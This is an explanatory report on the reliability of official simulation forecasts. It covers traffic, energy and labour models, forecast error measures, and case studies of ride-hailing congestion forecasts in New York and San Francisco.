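# How reliable government simulation forecasts of new technologies have been

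## What official models compute and how their forecasts are scored

Governments plan roads, power grids and training programmes years before anyone uses them, and much of that planning relies on simulation models. A simulation model is a computer program that uses equations to represent travellers, power plants or employers. It takes in assumptions about population, income, prices and laws, and calculates the result for a future year. National agencies, city authorities and intergovernmental bodies such as the International Energy Agency run such models. New technologies are hard to model this way because analysts fit the equations to behaviour recorded before the technology existed. Three American models, for traffic, energy and jobs, show where a new technology enters the calculation.

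### Travel demand models

A travel demand model simulates who travels where, when and by what means, and the traffic that results. According to *Building Blocks*, a university course text from BYU TransPoLab, the model needs data on where people live, work and study, and a description of the roads and transit services that connect those places. Its outputs are traffic volumes and levels of service, meaning how quickly and freely people can move.

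Most American regions have traditionally forecast travel in four steps. Trip generation estimates how many trips start and end in each zone. Trip distribution pairs the starts with the ends, for example by sending 400 morning trips from one suburb to the business district. Mode choice splits those 400 among cars, buses and trains. Route assignment puts each trip on particular roads or lines. Because crowded roads are slower, modellers usually feed the new travel times back into the earlier steps and repeat the run until the results stop changing much. Newer "activity-based" models simulate the linked choices of individual people over a whole day. The New York region's planning body uses one, and *Lessons Learned from the Implementation of New York Activity-Based Travel Model* (Chiao, Mohseni and Bhowmick) describes it as predicting people's destinations, modes, routes and trip times.

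Analysts typically estimate the equations from travel surveys, then adjust them until the model reproduces a base year's traffic counts, as the National Academies explain in NCHRP Report 934 (2020), a study of forecasting accuracy. NYMTC's *New York Best Practice Model (NYBPM)* page gives 2019 as the base year of the version released in 2023. A good match shows that the model can describe travel in the base year, but it is weak evidence about a mode that few people used that year and no evidence about a mode the model omits. Models can be slow to add new modes. In MWCOG's *Travel Demand Modeling Process*, the Washington region's planners list three car modes and four transit modes for both of their recent model generations, but ride-hailing only for the newer one.

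### The National Energy Modeling System

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, uses the National Energy Modeling System to project energy production, use and prices in its *Annual Energy Outlook*, which now runs to 2050. EIA's *The National Energy Modeling System* (2023) describes a set of linked modules: four for energy supply, four for demand (homes, commercial buildings, industry and transport), two for power plants and refineries, and others for the wider economy, world oil and emissions.

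The electricity module receives electricity demand from the demand modules and fuel prices from the supply modules, finds the cheapest way to meet that demand within environmental and operating limits, and returns an electricity price. That price changes how much electricity homes and factories use, which changes how much gas and coal power plants burn, which changes fuel prices. For each year of the projection, an integrating module runs all the modules in turn until supply and demand balance.

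EIA's analysts must supply the inputs that the system does not calculate, such as the starting cost and performance of a wind turbine and the date a new type of car goes on sale. Since the 1990s they have also built in some learning-by-doing, the idea behind the learning curve, in which a technology's unit cost falls regularly with each doubling of its cumulative production. Economic growth figures come from a commercial model of the US economy. A mistake in any of these inputs spreads to other results. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review*, which covers editions from 1982 to 2008, reports that errors in the initial oil price and growth figures pass into all the other prices and quantities, and that prices are affected more than quantities because equipment and contracts change slowly.

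### Occupational projections

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) starts with population projections from the Census Bureau. It multiplies the projected population of each age, sex and racial group by a projected participation rate, the share of the group that has a job or is looking for one. This gives the projected labour force, which influences the projection of total employment. BLS then divides total employment among industries, and each industry's employment among occupations. Technology enters largely in this last step, through analysts' judgements about the mix of staff that each industry will employ. Fullerton, Andreassen, Veneri and colleagues (1997), in *1995 BLS Projections*, recall that in 1984 the Bureau's analysts expected word processors to reduce the number of typists. The number did fall, by more than they had projected.

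### Projection and forecast

Most agencies describe their output as projections, which state what would happen if listed assumptions held, rather than forecasts, which state what the forecaster expects to happen. The distinction matters most for the reference case, the central run of an official model, in which analysts usually assume that current laws stay unchanged. In its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), EIA calls the outlook "not a set of predictions", renames the reference case the Counterfactual Baseline and warns readers against treating it as the most likely case. EIA also shows a range of outcomes by running ten side cases, each with an assumption changed. One holds the capital cost of zero-carbon power plants at its 2025 level, and another lowers that cost to 40% below the baseline's by 2050.

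A planner sizing a pipeline needs a number, and the central run is the one available, so readers often treat the projection as a forecast. When it proves wrong, the agency can reply that the assumptions changed.

A change in law is sometimes a fair explanation for a forecast's error. The law requires EIA to stay neutral on policy, so its baseline cannot include legislation that has not passed. A 1978 law restricted the burning of natural gas in power plants. Congress repealed it in 1987, gas use rose sharply, and EIA outlooks from around that time put gas consumption in 2000 much too low. EIA had stated its assumption that the law would stay in place, so a reader who expected repeal could have given the figures less weight.

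The defense that a forecast was conditional on its assumptions is weaker when the same assumption repeatedly fails in the same direction. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) acknowledges that letting tax credits expire on schedule in the model led it to underestimate renewable power, since lawmakers kept extending them. After the second or third extension, readers could fairly expect a prominent side case with the credits renewed. The defense is an excuse when the failed assumption was what people consulted the forecast to learn. EIA's older review acknowledges that early outlooks typically assumed much slower technological progress than occurred, though no law prevented the agency from assuming faster progress.

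Analysts can test whether wrong inputs caused a forecast's error by rerunning the model with the true inputs. If the model is lost, they can adjust the forecast with elasticities, which give the percentage change in traffic for each 1% change in an input such as income. Either method removes the error that came from the inputs, and any that remains came from the model or from unidentified causes. The National Academies' *Deep Dives*, a chapter of Report 934, reproduces results from Andersson and colleagues (2017), who had no access to the older Swedish models. They used elasticities from the current model to correct past national traffic forecasts for population, fuel price, fuel economy, car ownership and economic growth. One forecast made in 1992 put traffic growth from 1991 to 2013 at 41%. Correcting the inputs lowered this to 24%, and actual growth was 20%. Across all the forecasts, correction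 removed about two-thirds of the error.

American road projects gave a more mixed result. For a bypass around Cynthiana, Kentucky, correcting the inputs cut the shortfall in traffic from 27% to 8%, mostly because planners had overestimated traffic entering from outside the area. For the Indian Street Bridge in Florida, it cut the shortfall only from 60% to 56%, and the researchers could not explain the rest. They concluded that correcting the inputs removed most of the error in four of five cases. This overstates the result, because in their summary table only the Cynthiana error shrinks by more than half.

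Even a successful correction shows only that the equations were not at fault. Kentucky still built its bypass for traffic that did not come, whichever part of the calculation was wrong. The National Academies team calls the general excuse that the future is uncertain and all forecasts are wrong "far too glib".

### Measures of error

The basic measure is the percentage error:

percentage error = 100 × (actual − forecast) ÷ forecast

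A negative value means that the forecast was too high. The National Academies team divides by the forecast because it is known at publication, so planners can apply the record of past errors to a new forecast. The BLS evaluators subtract the outcome from the forecast and divide by the outcome. The choice of divisor hardly matters for small errors, but it can matter a lot for a new technology. If an agency forecasts 20,000 users and the actual number is 60,000, the error is 200% of the forecast but only 67% of the outcome. When the divisor is the outcome, an underestimate can never exceed 100%, no matter how far the outcome exceeds the forecast. The ratio of outcome to forecast, which is 3 in this example, avoids this problem.

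The BLS projected a 1995 labour force of 129.2 million, and the actual figure was 132.3 million. Fullerton and colleagues report an error of 2.8%, but the shortfall is 2.4% of the actual labour force; dividing by the 1984 labour force gives 2.8%. Both percentages are small, partly because most of the 1995 labour force already existed when the BLS made the projection. The BLS missed about a sixth of the growth since 1984. For a technology that starts near zero, the level and the growth are almost the same number, so missing a sixth of the growth means missing about a sixth of the level.

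To score many forecasts together, evaluators take two averages:

mean percentage error = sum of the percentage errors ÷ number of forecasts

mean absolute percentage error = sum of the percentage errors, ignoring plus and minus signs ÷ number of forecasts

Mean percentage error measures bias, the tendency to err in one direction. Mean absolute percentage error measures the typical size of a miss. Two forecasts with errors of +20% and −20% have a mean error of zero and a mean absolute error of 20%. EIA also calculates the share of its projections that were too high, which should be close to half if there is no bias.

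A cruder test is whether the quantity rose or fell as forecast. The BLS got the direction right for typists but wrong for white men aged 65 to 69. It expected their participation rate to fall from 24.8% to 16.8%, but the rate rose to 27.4%. A survey redesign in 1994 accounts for part of that rise, so errors in measuring outcomes can also affect a forecast's score.

None of these scores shows whether the model was worth building. For that, evaluators compare it with a naive benchmark, a simple rule such as "shares stay as they are" or "last decade's growth continues":

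skill = 1 − (model's mean absolute error ÷ benchmark's mean absolute error)

A skill of zero means that the model did no better than the rule, and a negative skill means that it did worse. In Report 934, forecasts from regional travel models had a mean absolute error of 16.9%, against 22.2% for forecasts that extended past traffic counts, which gives a skill of 0.24. Forecasters used the two methods on different roads, so part of the gap may reflect roads that were easier to forecast. In the Swedish comparison of model and trend for the same years, the model's error was about 60% of the trend's.

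When an agency publishes a range, evaluators can also check whether the outcome fell within it, but the result means little unless they know how the agency chose the range. The National Academies team derived its ranges from past errors. For a road with a forecast of 30,000 vehicles a day, it expects actual traffic between 17,898 and 45,578 in nine cases out of ten, and a later evaluator can check whether nine in ten fell in that range. Side cases have no such probability attached. Their width depends on what the analysts thought worth trying, and US gas production has in some years exceeded even EIA's high-supply case. EIA's 2026 outlook covers economic growth of 1.2% to 2.2% a year to 2050, but actual growth averaged 2.2% from 2000 to 2025, so the top of the range only equals the recent average. EIA says this is because its supplier's economic model comes in only three versions, and it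 plans to widen the range.

How much error is acceptable depends on how a forecast is used. Neal Rosenthal, who introduced the BLS evaluation, wrote that there are no accepted criteria for telling good projections from bad ones, and proposed that an error matters only if a perfect projection would have led the user to a different decision. Highway engineers use a version of this rule, under which a forecast is good enough if it is within half a lane's capacity of the actual traffic.

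### Uptake and effect

Uptake, the use of a technology at a given date, is fairly easy to score because someone can usually count the vehicles, panels or subscribers. The technology's effect on a whole system is harder to score. It is the difference between total traffic, energy use or employment with the technology and the total without it. Nobody observes the total without it, so analysts have to estimate that number, which is called the counterfactual.

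Scoring a forecast is manageable for a single road. British evaluators compare the forecast for the existing network with a traffic count from before construction, and the forecast for the improved network with a count from after opening. This helps them separate errors about background growth from errors about the road itself. A technology that spreads through a whole city over several years has no such clear before and after, so researchers must use their own model to estimate what would have happened without it, and any errors in that model affect the score.

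It helps to split the effect into parts. For a new kind of vehicle service:

extra miles = vehicles × share of their travel that is additional × miles per vehicle

"Additional" travel is driving that would not otherwise have happened. The rest is substitution, which replaces miles people would have driven in another car. The figures below are invented.

| | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast |
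|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 20,000 | 60,000 | 3 |
| Share of travel that is additional | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Miles per vehicle per day | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Extra miles per day | 200,000 | 3,000,000 | 15 |

The forecast is too low by a factor of 15, the product of a factor of 3 for uptake and a factor of 5 for behaviour. Better data on only one of these would correct only part of the error. Even with the right number of vehicles, the forecast would have been 600,000 extra miles a day, a fifth of the outcome. The extra miles are also hard to measure, because the 60,000 vehicles drive 6 million miles a day and an odometer cannot separate the additional half from the rest. Counting every mile as additional would put the error at a factor of 30.

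Errors can also cancel out. Suppose the same forecast is compared with an outcome in which there are 40,000 vehicles and 5% of their travel is additional. Extra traffic is again 200,000 miles a day, so the forecast looks perfect, although uptake was double what the forecasters expected and the behavioural effect was half. The errors would show up if the city acted on the model and took 20,000 vehicles off the road. The model would predict a reduction of 200,000 miles a day, but the actual reduction would be 100,000.

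The BLS correctly projected that 66.6% of the population would be in the labour force in 1995, but only because its errors for different groups offset each other. For example, it overestimated the participation rate of white women aged 25 to 29 by about six percentage points and underestimated the rate for those aged 55 to 59 by almost nine. Its projection of the total labour force was still 3.1 million too low because the Census Bureau had projected 4.8 million too few people. At a participation rate of 66.6%, that accounts for the whole gap.

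### The usual error in road traffic forecasts

Ordinary road forecasts provide a baseline for judging forecasts of new technologies. The National Academies' Report 934 compares forecast and counted traffic for 1,291 road projects in six US states and four European countries, using the first available count after each project opened. According to its *Conclusions* chapter, traffic averaged 5.6% below forecast, and the mean absolute error was 17%. For nine projects in ten, traffic was between 38% below forecast and 37% above. For individual stretches of road, the mean absolute error was 25%.

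Much of the bias seems to come from the 2008 recession. The researchers found that each extra percentage point of unemployment in the opening year lowered traffic by about 3% relative to forecast, and that forecasters tended to assume current economic conditions would last. The project's researchers later adjusted the counts for the high unemployment of 2008 to 2014, and the average moved from 5.6% below forecast to 1.3% above. The spread of errors did not narrow, so the recession does not explain the misses of 20% or 30% on single roads.

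The sample's makeup makes forecasters look better. It consists of whatever records agencies had kept, about 90% of the projects opened in 2003 or later, and almost half were repaving jobs on roads that already carried traffic. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2013), which covers 210 larger transport projects in 14 countries, found larger errors. Half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, and nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high, with an average overestimate of 106%. The paper also found no improvement over 30 years. The Report 934 team did find improvement, but cautioned that forecasting may have become easier, as agencies built fewer big projects and the long rise in driving per person levelled off.

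These errors were mostly harmless for decisions about road width. About 95% of the forecasts were accurate to within half a lane. In 1% of cases the road needed more lanes than the forecast implied, and in 4% fewer lanes would have been enough. Road agencies make errors of 20% even without a new technology, so an error of that size in a technology forecast is not a sign that the model failed to account for the technology. An error by a factor of three or more is far outside the usual range.

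## Ride-hailing in New York: a 2016 forecast of little extra congestion

Uber began operating in New York in 2011. By 2015 its growth had become a political fight, partly because city transport officials reported in June that Manhattan traffic had slowed by 9%. The City Council prepared a bill that would have held the company's growth to 1% during a yearlong study, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New York City strikes Uber deal* (2015). Uber spent $3 million on advertisements against Mayor Bill de Blasio, who wanted the cap. The two sides settled on 22 July, the day before the planned vote (Insurance Journal 2015, carrying an Associated Press report). Uber would give the city ride data, and the city would shelve the cap during a four-month study of traffic. Officials kept the right to impose a cap if the study showed it was needed, as amNewYork reported in *De Blasio administration dropping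 plan to cap Uber, for now*.

The answer depended heavily on how many app-based trips replaced trips in other cars. Two weeks before the deal, a writer for Streetsblog NYC, a transport news site, tested this with a traffic model built to assess road tolls. The resulting article, *Uber and Manhattan Gridlock Are Rising Together* (2015), attributes three-quarters of the slowdown to app-based cars if their growth did not reduce yellow-cab and private-car use, a condition the writer called "a big if".

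### The study's conclusions

The City of New York published its 12-page *For-Hire Vehicle Transportation Study* (2016) in January 2016. According to The Forum's *City Releases For-Hire Vehicle Report* (2016), the consultants McKinsey & Co. and a former city transport official carried out the study, which cost about $2 million. It focuses on the central business district, the part of Manhattan south of 60th Street, where average speeds had fallen by nearly 10% in two years.

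The study attributes the slowdown mainly to freight, construction and population growth. It found that app-based trips in the district were largely replacing yellow-cab trips and so added no vehicle miles, and that total vehicle miles were flat from 2014 to 2015. For the next five years it expected "modest declines in vehicle speed" in the district. It projected that if only the hired-car market changed, congestion in 2020 would be comparable to 2015. The city therefore advised against a cap "at this time".

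The statement about 2020 is a projection because it holds everything else constant, but like a forecast, it helped settle a policy question. A week after the release, TransitCenter's *Inside City Hall's "Uber Report"* (2016) treated the finding as clear and extended it to the decline in bus speeds.

### How the analysts reached them

The analysts started from the New York Best Practice Model, the region's travel demand model, which gave them vehicle miles for 2010 and 2020. They needed 2014 and 2015, so for private cars and trucks they drew a straight line between the two runs:

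miles in 2015 = miles in 2010 + 5/10 × (miles in 2020 − miles in 2010)

For 2014 the fraction is 4/10, so the change from 2014 to 2015 is a tenth of the change the model gave for the decade, whatever drivers did in 2015. The analysts then used a survey to adjust the private-car figure for residents who had switched to the apps.

The analysts estimated the mileage of hired cars more carefully. Yellow taxis record where each trip starts and ends, and the analysts put each trip on the shortest path through the model's road network. Uber supplied the mileage of its paid trips. The analysts scaled this up only slightly to cover its competitors, because Uber made 99.5% of app-based pickups in the first half of 2015. They had no 2014 data on traditional car services, so they estimated it by applying the regional model's growth rates in reverse. They estimated the miles that app drivers covered without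 a passenger by adjusting the yellow-taxi pattern using a survey of drivers.

The consumer survey covered 1,850 New Yorkers, 1,000 of whom had recently used a hired car, and asked how they chose between ways of travelling. The driver survey covered 2,540 of the 45,000 licensed drivers the city contacted.

The analysts converted miles into speeds using curves that relate traffic speed to the ratio of volume to road capacity. Speed falls nonlinearly as volume rises, and the district's roads are near capacity at busy hours, so an error in miles can produce a disproportionate error in speed.

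The study described three scenarios for 2020. In the first, app-based services had already peaked. In the other two they kept growing, either by drawing new car trips from transit, walking and cycling or only by displacing taxis. The study gives no growth rate, mileage or speed for any scenario, so evaluators cannot calculate a percentage error. They can judge the forecast only by the word "modest", which the study applies even to the scenario with new car trips.

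The analysts warned that app-based trip records were less complete than taxi records, and that growth in additional trips could jam busy intersections even if the district's average speed barely changed. They also said their model indicated the direction of change but not its size, which leaves little support for the word "modest".

The most important warning was about shared rides, in which an app puts strangers travelling the same way into one car. Traffic would fall if 11–13% of taxi and app-based trips became shared, but a switch to shared rides by less than 1% of transit riders would be enough to cancel that reduction. In 2014, subways and buses carried 2,543 million trips in the city and hired cars carried 235 million, so 1% of transit trips is about 25 million, or 11% of hired-car trips. The forecast of little extra traffic was therefore reliable only if almost nobody left the subway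 or bus.

### The first objections

Streetsblog NYC's *Inside the City Hall Uber Traffic Study*, published by the same writer on the day of the release, objects that the finding of substitution seemed to come from model estimates for 2010 and 2020, interpolated to 2014 and 2015, although the city had complete taxi records and Uber was opening its records.

This criticism was partly mistaken, because a note under the study's mileage chart shows that the taxi and Uber figures did come from trip records. The mileage for private cars and trucks, which made up most of the district's traffic, was interpolated, and the criticism still weakens that part of the study. The study lists freight first among the causes of the slowdown, but its truck mileage came from the straight-line interpolation, and it gives no figure for the growth in deliveries. The writer also noted that construction permits had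 risen only 6–7% since 2009, the bottom of a recession, and that the study did not estimate how many lanes the permitted work closed.

Another complaint was that the mileage chart implied that app-based cars made up about 15% of the district's hired-car traffic, whereas *New York Times* analysts had put Uber's market share at 25% the previous summer. The two figures may measure different things, so the gap is weaker evidence than the interpolation.

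Some evidence already suggested that Uber rides were not only replacing taxi rides. In December 2015 the news site FiveThirtyEight found that between 4 and 7 p.m. Uber was gaining more Manhattan riders than taxis were losing (Rojc 2015, *Uber's Impact on the New York Rush Hour*).

### Growth after June 2015

Bruce Schaller, a former deputy transport commissioner, helped prepare the 2016 study, but his own analysis a year later, *Unsustainable* (Schaller 2017), reached a different result. He still held that the apps at first grew mostly by attracting yellow-cab passengers. But their ridership had tripled since June 2015, to 500,000 passengers a day, far outpacing the fall in taxi rides. The apps added 600 million miles of driving in 2016. In Manhattan and the nearby parts of Brooklyn and Queens, the added driving was about 7% of all vehicle miles. The period City Hall examined had ended in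 June 2015, according to Streetsblog NYC's *It's Settled* (2017).

The study was thus roughly right about which trips ride-hailing replaced in the months it covered, but wrong to project that pattern forward. Schaller found that passengers later came mostly from transit, walking and cycling. Price helps explain the change. A taxi ride had traditionally cost four or five times as much as a subway or bus ride, but by 2016 a shared app ride in rush-hour Manhattan cost less than twice the transit fare. The city had surveyed consumers in September 2015, before prices fell and the companies heavily promoted shared rides, so the survey could not show how people would respond to those changes.

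The city's own figures later supported the same conclusion. In a 2017 survey in the New York City Department of Transportation's *New York City Mobility Report* (2018), 50% of app users had replaced transit trips with a hired car. App-based services carried 92.5 million trips in 2016. If half of those would otherwise have been on transit, about 46 million trips switched, or 1.9% of that year's subway and bus trips. That is about twice the level at which the 2016 study expected the benefit of shared rides to disappear, and many of these trips were not shared.

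Replacing taxi trips with app-based trips also added traffic, even without adding trips. For every 10 miles with a passenger, a yellow cab drove another seven or eight miles empty and an app-based car 12 or 13, according to Schaller's figures. Replacing a taxi trip with an app trip of the same length therefore raised total mileage by nearly 30%. The gap may be somewhat smaller because Schaller's mileage totals include drivers' personal use of their cars. Even so, the 2016 study's reasoning that substituted trips do not increase vehicle miles holds only if both kinds of car drive equally far without passengers.

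Schaller Consulting's second report, *Empty Seats, Full Streets*, covers taxis and app-based cars together in the business district on weekdays from 2013 to 2017. Trips rose by 15%, but mileage rose by 36%, because trips were longer and cars spent more of their mileage empty. The number of vehicles on the streets rose by 59%, because slower traffic kept each car there longer. Counting only trips would therefore have missed about three-quarters of the growth in vehicles. But some of that growth was a result of congestion, since anything that slowed traffic would have raised the number of vehicles.

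The city could not have foreseen the extra congestion using the regional model. Schaller noted that such models undercounted taxi and hired-car trips and did not account for the growth in app-based services, according to *Unsustainable*, Urbanism Next's summary of the 2017 report.

### How much of the slowdown came from ride-hailing

The next official assessment was the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission and Department of Transportation's *Improving Efficiency and Managing Growth in New York's For-Hire Vehicle Sector* (2019). It uses "for-hire vehicles" to mean app-based cars and traditional car services but not taxis. Their number grew from under 40,000 in 2010 to over 120,000 in 2019. The city first counted them separately in autumn 2018, using cameras and licence plates at 51 locations. They made up nearly 30% of the Manhattan traffic sampled, or about half when combined with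 taxis. App-based cars in Manhattan south of 96th Street spent 41% of their time without a passenger. Average weekday speeds in Midtown fell from 6.1 mph in November 2010 to 4.3 mph in November 2018. The agencies call the growth of the sector "certainly an important factor" but not the only cause.

These figures show that ride-hailing put many more cars on the street, but not how fast traffic would have moved without them. The 30% share includes car services that existed before Uber and trips that replaced taxi rides. The timing of the slowdown also complicates any simple account. The Department of Transportation's annual averages, from taxi GPS records, are:

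| Year | South of 60th Street (mph) | Midtown core (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 9.1 | 6.4 |
| 2011 | 8.8 | 6.1 |
| 2012 | 9.1 | 6.5 |
| 2013 | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| 2014 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| 2015 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| 2016 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| 2017 | 7.1 | 5.0 |

South of 60th Street, the average speed fell by 2.0 mph between 2012 and 2017, but 1.7 mph of that drop had occurred by 2015, before most of the growth in app-based trips. From 2015 to 2017, while app ridership rose sharply, the average speed fell by only 0.3 mph, or 4%. By this measure alone, the 2016 forecast of a modest decline was correct up to 2017, even though it was wrong about why people would use the apps and how many would.

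One likely reason is that other traffic shrank. The number of vehicles entering Manhattan south of 60th Street fell in 2016, so extra app-based cars may have filled space that private drivers left. If so, two errors partly offset each other. The forecast also covered the wrong area, since most of the added driving was outside the business district, according to Streetsblog's account of Schaller's findings. Bus speeds between 2015 and 2017 also fell more noticeably in the outer boroughs than in the district.

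According to the best statistical evidence, ride-hailing caused more of the slowdown before 2015 than the city concluded. Mangrum and Molnar (2020), in *The marginal congestion of a taxi in New York City*, used the city's partial deregulation of taxi licences as a natural experiment. The policy put more taxis on certain streets and cut speeds there by 8–9%. They combined this result with counts of vehicles in aerial photographs to estimate how much each added vehicle slows traffic. By their estimate, new ride-hailing cars account for most of the slowdown in Midtown since 2013.

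This conflicts with the 2016 study, whose evidence is weaker on this point. Its mileage comparison starts in 2014, a year after speeds began to fall, and miles are a poor measure of crowding in slow traffic. If vehicles drive the same distance at 7.4 mph instead of 8.0 mph, they spend 8% more time on the street. The 2019 report uses vehicle hours for this reason.

Mangrum and Molnar's estimate applies only to Midtown. According to WNYC's *Uber and Lyft Are Making Traffic Worse, Report Says*, Schaller said the effect on speeds across the wider city was hard to determine because the city lacked detailed data on private cars and delivery trucks. Researchers in San Francisco later addressed the same problem by comparing observed traffic with a simulation of the city without ride-hailing.

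### The 2019 model and the cruising cap

In August 2018 the City Council paused new for-hire licences for a year and ordered the study that became the 2019 report. The engineering consultancy HDR built an economic model for the study. The model calculates how many rides people want and how many hours drivers work, and finds where the two balance for trips between 24 parts of the city. Its inputs included millions of trip records from June 2018 and data from the regional travel model.

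The analysts first ran the model for 2020 with no new policy. This baseline included two measures that had taken effect in February 2019, a state surcharge on trips in the Manhattan core (south of 96th Street) and a minimum pay rule for drivers. The analysts assumed that the licence pause would expire and that demand would grow from June 2018 to mid-2020 by about 1% in the core and by 50% elsewhere. They acknowledged that 50% might be too high, because growth outside the core had slowed significantly since the work began.

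They then compared several policies with that baseline. The main one was a cap on "cruising", which the report defines as all time without a passenger, whether the driver is waiting for a request or driving to a pickup. Companies would have to cut cruising in the core from 41% of driving time to 31%. The model lowered fares to fill more cars until it reached the target or until the companies' commission fell to half its baseline level. If cruising was still too high, it removed drivers from the core and sent them to other areas. These are the predictions for the evening peak:

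| Policy | For-hire vehicle hours in core | Wait in core | Wait elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% cruising cap | −21% | +11% | −3% |
| Limit on licences | −4% | +3% | +15% |
| Cap and licence limit | −24% | +13% | +9% |

Much of the 21% follows from simple arithmetic. Cruising made up 39.8% of evening-peak driving time in June 2018. Cutting it to 31% while carrying the same passengers for the same time would reduce vehicle hours by about 13%. The rest depends on assumptions about behaviour, such as how many riders switch to taxis when waits grow longer. The model also assumed that companies would comply, and left out any period of adjustment.

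For-hire vehicles were about 30% of traffic, so a 21% cut in their hours would have reduced total traffic by only roughly 6%, and by less once taxis replaced some of those hours.

The Taxi and Limousine Commission adopted the cruising cap in August 2019. It was to start at 36% in February 2020 and fall to 31% six months later. Uber and Lyft sued, and on 23 December 2019 the New York County Supreme Court, a state trial court, annulled the rule as "arbitrary and capricious" in *Zehn-NY LLC v New York City Taxi & Limousine Commn* (2019). Justice Lyle Frank objected that the commission had not explained why cruising should include the drive to a passenger who had already booked.

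Whether the cap would bind depended on that definition. According to the 2019 report, an average 20-minute trip in the core also required about eight minutes of waiting and five and a half of driving to the pickup. Waiting alone was about 24% of the total time, so the industry as a whole already met a 31% cap under the narrower definition.

Frank also criticised the modelling. The commission had not given the companies the economic modelling they had requested, so the court could not judge whether the rule was rational. The analysts had tested caps of 31%, 26% and 21%, and Frank found little reason for choosing 31%, which should have been a result of the analysis, not its starting point. Frank also questioned an elasticity that the analysts took from an earlier report on driver pay. That report cited the wrong source for the figure, which its authors had actually set after consulting Uber's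 chief economist, who strongly disputed that it was reasonable. These problems left the public unable to check the predicted 21%, though they do not show that it was wrong.

The city appealed, then withdrew the appeal by agreement in March 2021 (*Zehn-NY LLC v New York City Taxi & Limousine Commission*, Appellate Division, First Department, 2021). The cap never took effect, so its predicted results can't be compared with actual ones.

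The 2020 baseline can't be checked either. It assumed that the city would lift the pause on licences, but the city kept the restriction. The pandemic then ruled out even a rough comparison. Lockdown emptied the streets from March 2020, so even an error of half in a forecast of mid-2020 demand would not show how good the model was. *Toward the "New Normal"* (2020), a paper on the city's traffic that year, reports a surge in speeding and new patterns of traffic volume.

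The state surcharge is a partial test of whether fewer trips bring faster traffic. It cut taxi and ride-hailing trips in Manhattan by 11% but did not reduce congestion, according to NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *NYC's ride-hailing fee failed to ease Manhattan traffic*. The 2019 report predicted changes in trips, vehicle hours and waiting times under each policy, but no change in traffic speed.

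The licence limit survived, and new licences are available only for wheelchair-accessible cars. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026) counts 103,618 for-hire vehicles, 14% fewer than in August 2019. The model had predicted that a limit on its own would lengthen waits outside the core by 15% relative to the baseline. The average wait across the city was 5.4 minutes in January 2026, within the range of 4.5 to 6.6 minutes seen since 2018, and trips outside Manhattan were still growing. Demand after the pandemic differed from demand in the model, so the stable waits are only weak evidence against the prediction.

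## Ride-hailing in San Francisco: measuring the effect a travel model left out

In 2016, New York found that ride-hailing apps had added little congestion, based partly on a regional model that did not account for the apps' growth. San Francisco's official model also left out that growth, and researchers there used the omission to measure how ride-hailing affected traffic.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), which monitors the city's congestion, plans roads and transit using a model called SF-CHAMP (San Francisco Chained Activity Modeling Process). This activity-based model simulates a weekday's travel for about 7.5 million Bay Area residents. It assigns their trips to a network that includes every street in San Francisco, and calculates traffic and travel times for five periods of the day.

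Version 5.2.0 had a base year of 2010, when ride-hailing barely existed, and did not include it as a travel option. By late 2016, Uber and Lyft cars made about 170,000 trips on a typical weekday, or 15% of vehicle trips in the city, according to KQED's *Uber, Lyft Are Biggest Contributors to Slowdown in S.F. Traffic* (2018). Any forecast for 2016 from this version would have missed those trips, even if its population and job figures were accurate.

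### Using the gap as a counterfactual

Erhardt, Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, ran SF-CHAMP for 2016 with the city's actual population, employment, roads and transit. ("Transportation network company" is California's legal term for a firm like Uber.) Because these inputs were correct and the model left out ride-hailing, the rerun served as an estimate of 2016 traffic without it.

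The team also needed to know where the ride-hailing cars were, but the companies did not share their data. Researchers at Northeastern University instead collected the cars' positions from the two companies' programming interfaces every five seconds for six weeks in November and December 2016. The interfaces showed only available cars, so a car disappeared when its driver accepted a ride and reappeared after the drop-off. The researchers inferred a trip between those two points and assigned it to the shortest path through SF-CHAMP's network. This puts some pickups in slightly the wrong place, because the driver still had to reach the passenger after accepting the ride.

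The observed speeds came from INRIX, a company that sells GPS traffic data, and covered the same weeks of 2010 and 2016. The road segments averaged 0.3 miles in length and together carried about 70% of the city's driving.

Speeds cannot go straight into a regression on traffic volumes, because the two are not linearly related. SF-CHAMP uses this curve:

travel time = free-flow time × (1 + α × (volume ÷ capacity)^β)

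Free-flow time is the travel time on an empty road, and α and β are constants. With the common textbook values of 0.15 and 4, raising traffic from 100% to 120% of capacity doubles the delay. The team solved the equation for volume, which turned each observed travel time into an "implied volume", the amount of traffic that would produce it. They then estimated a regression across 7,081 combinations of road segment and time of day:

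change in implied volume = 0.92 × change in SF-CHAMP volume + 0.69 × ride-hailing volume + effect of kerb stops

The regression also accounted for construction on one parkway in 2010. Because it used changes over time, fixed features of a street, such as its shape, dropped out.

The 0.92 coefficient is close to 1, as it should be if each extra simulated car adds about one car's worth of congestion. The main result is the 0.69 coefficient, which would be 0 if ride-hailing only replaced other cars and 1 if it replaced none. It implies that 100 ride-hailing cars on a road displaced about 31 others. Without the ride-hailing terms, the first coefficient rose to 1.78, which means congestion had grown far more than population, jobs and road changes could explain.

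### How much of the congestion came from ride-hailing

Applying the regression to the whole network gave these weekday totals for the roads studied:

| | 2010 | 2016 without ride-hailing | 2016 with ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles | 4.92 million | 5.28 million (+7%) | 5.56 million (+13%) |
| Hours of delay | 64,900 | 79,400 (+22%) | 105,400 (+62%) |
| Average speed (mph) | 24.0 | 22.9 | 20.9 |

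Delay is the time drivers lose compared with free-flowing traffic. Observed travel times gave a slightly larger increase, 69%.

If SFCTA had forecast 2016 traffic with perfect inputs but without ride-hailing, its estimate of vehicle miles would have been only 5% too low. That is well inside the 17% average error for ordinary road forecasts, so traffic counts alone would hardly have revealed the omission. But actual delay would have been a third higher than forecast, and the forecast would have missed nearly two-thirds of the growth in delay.

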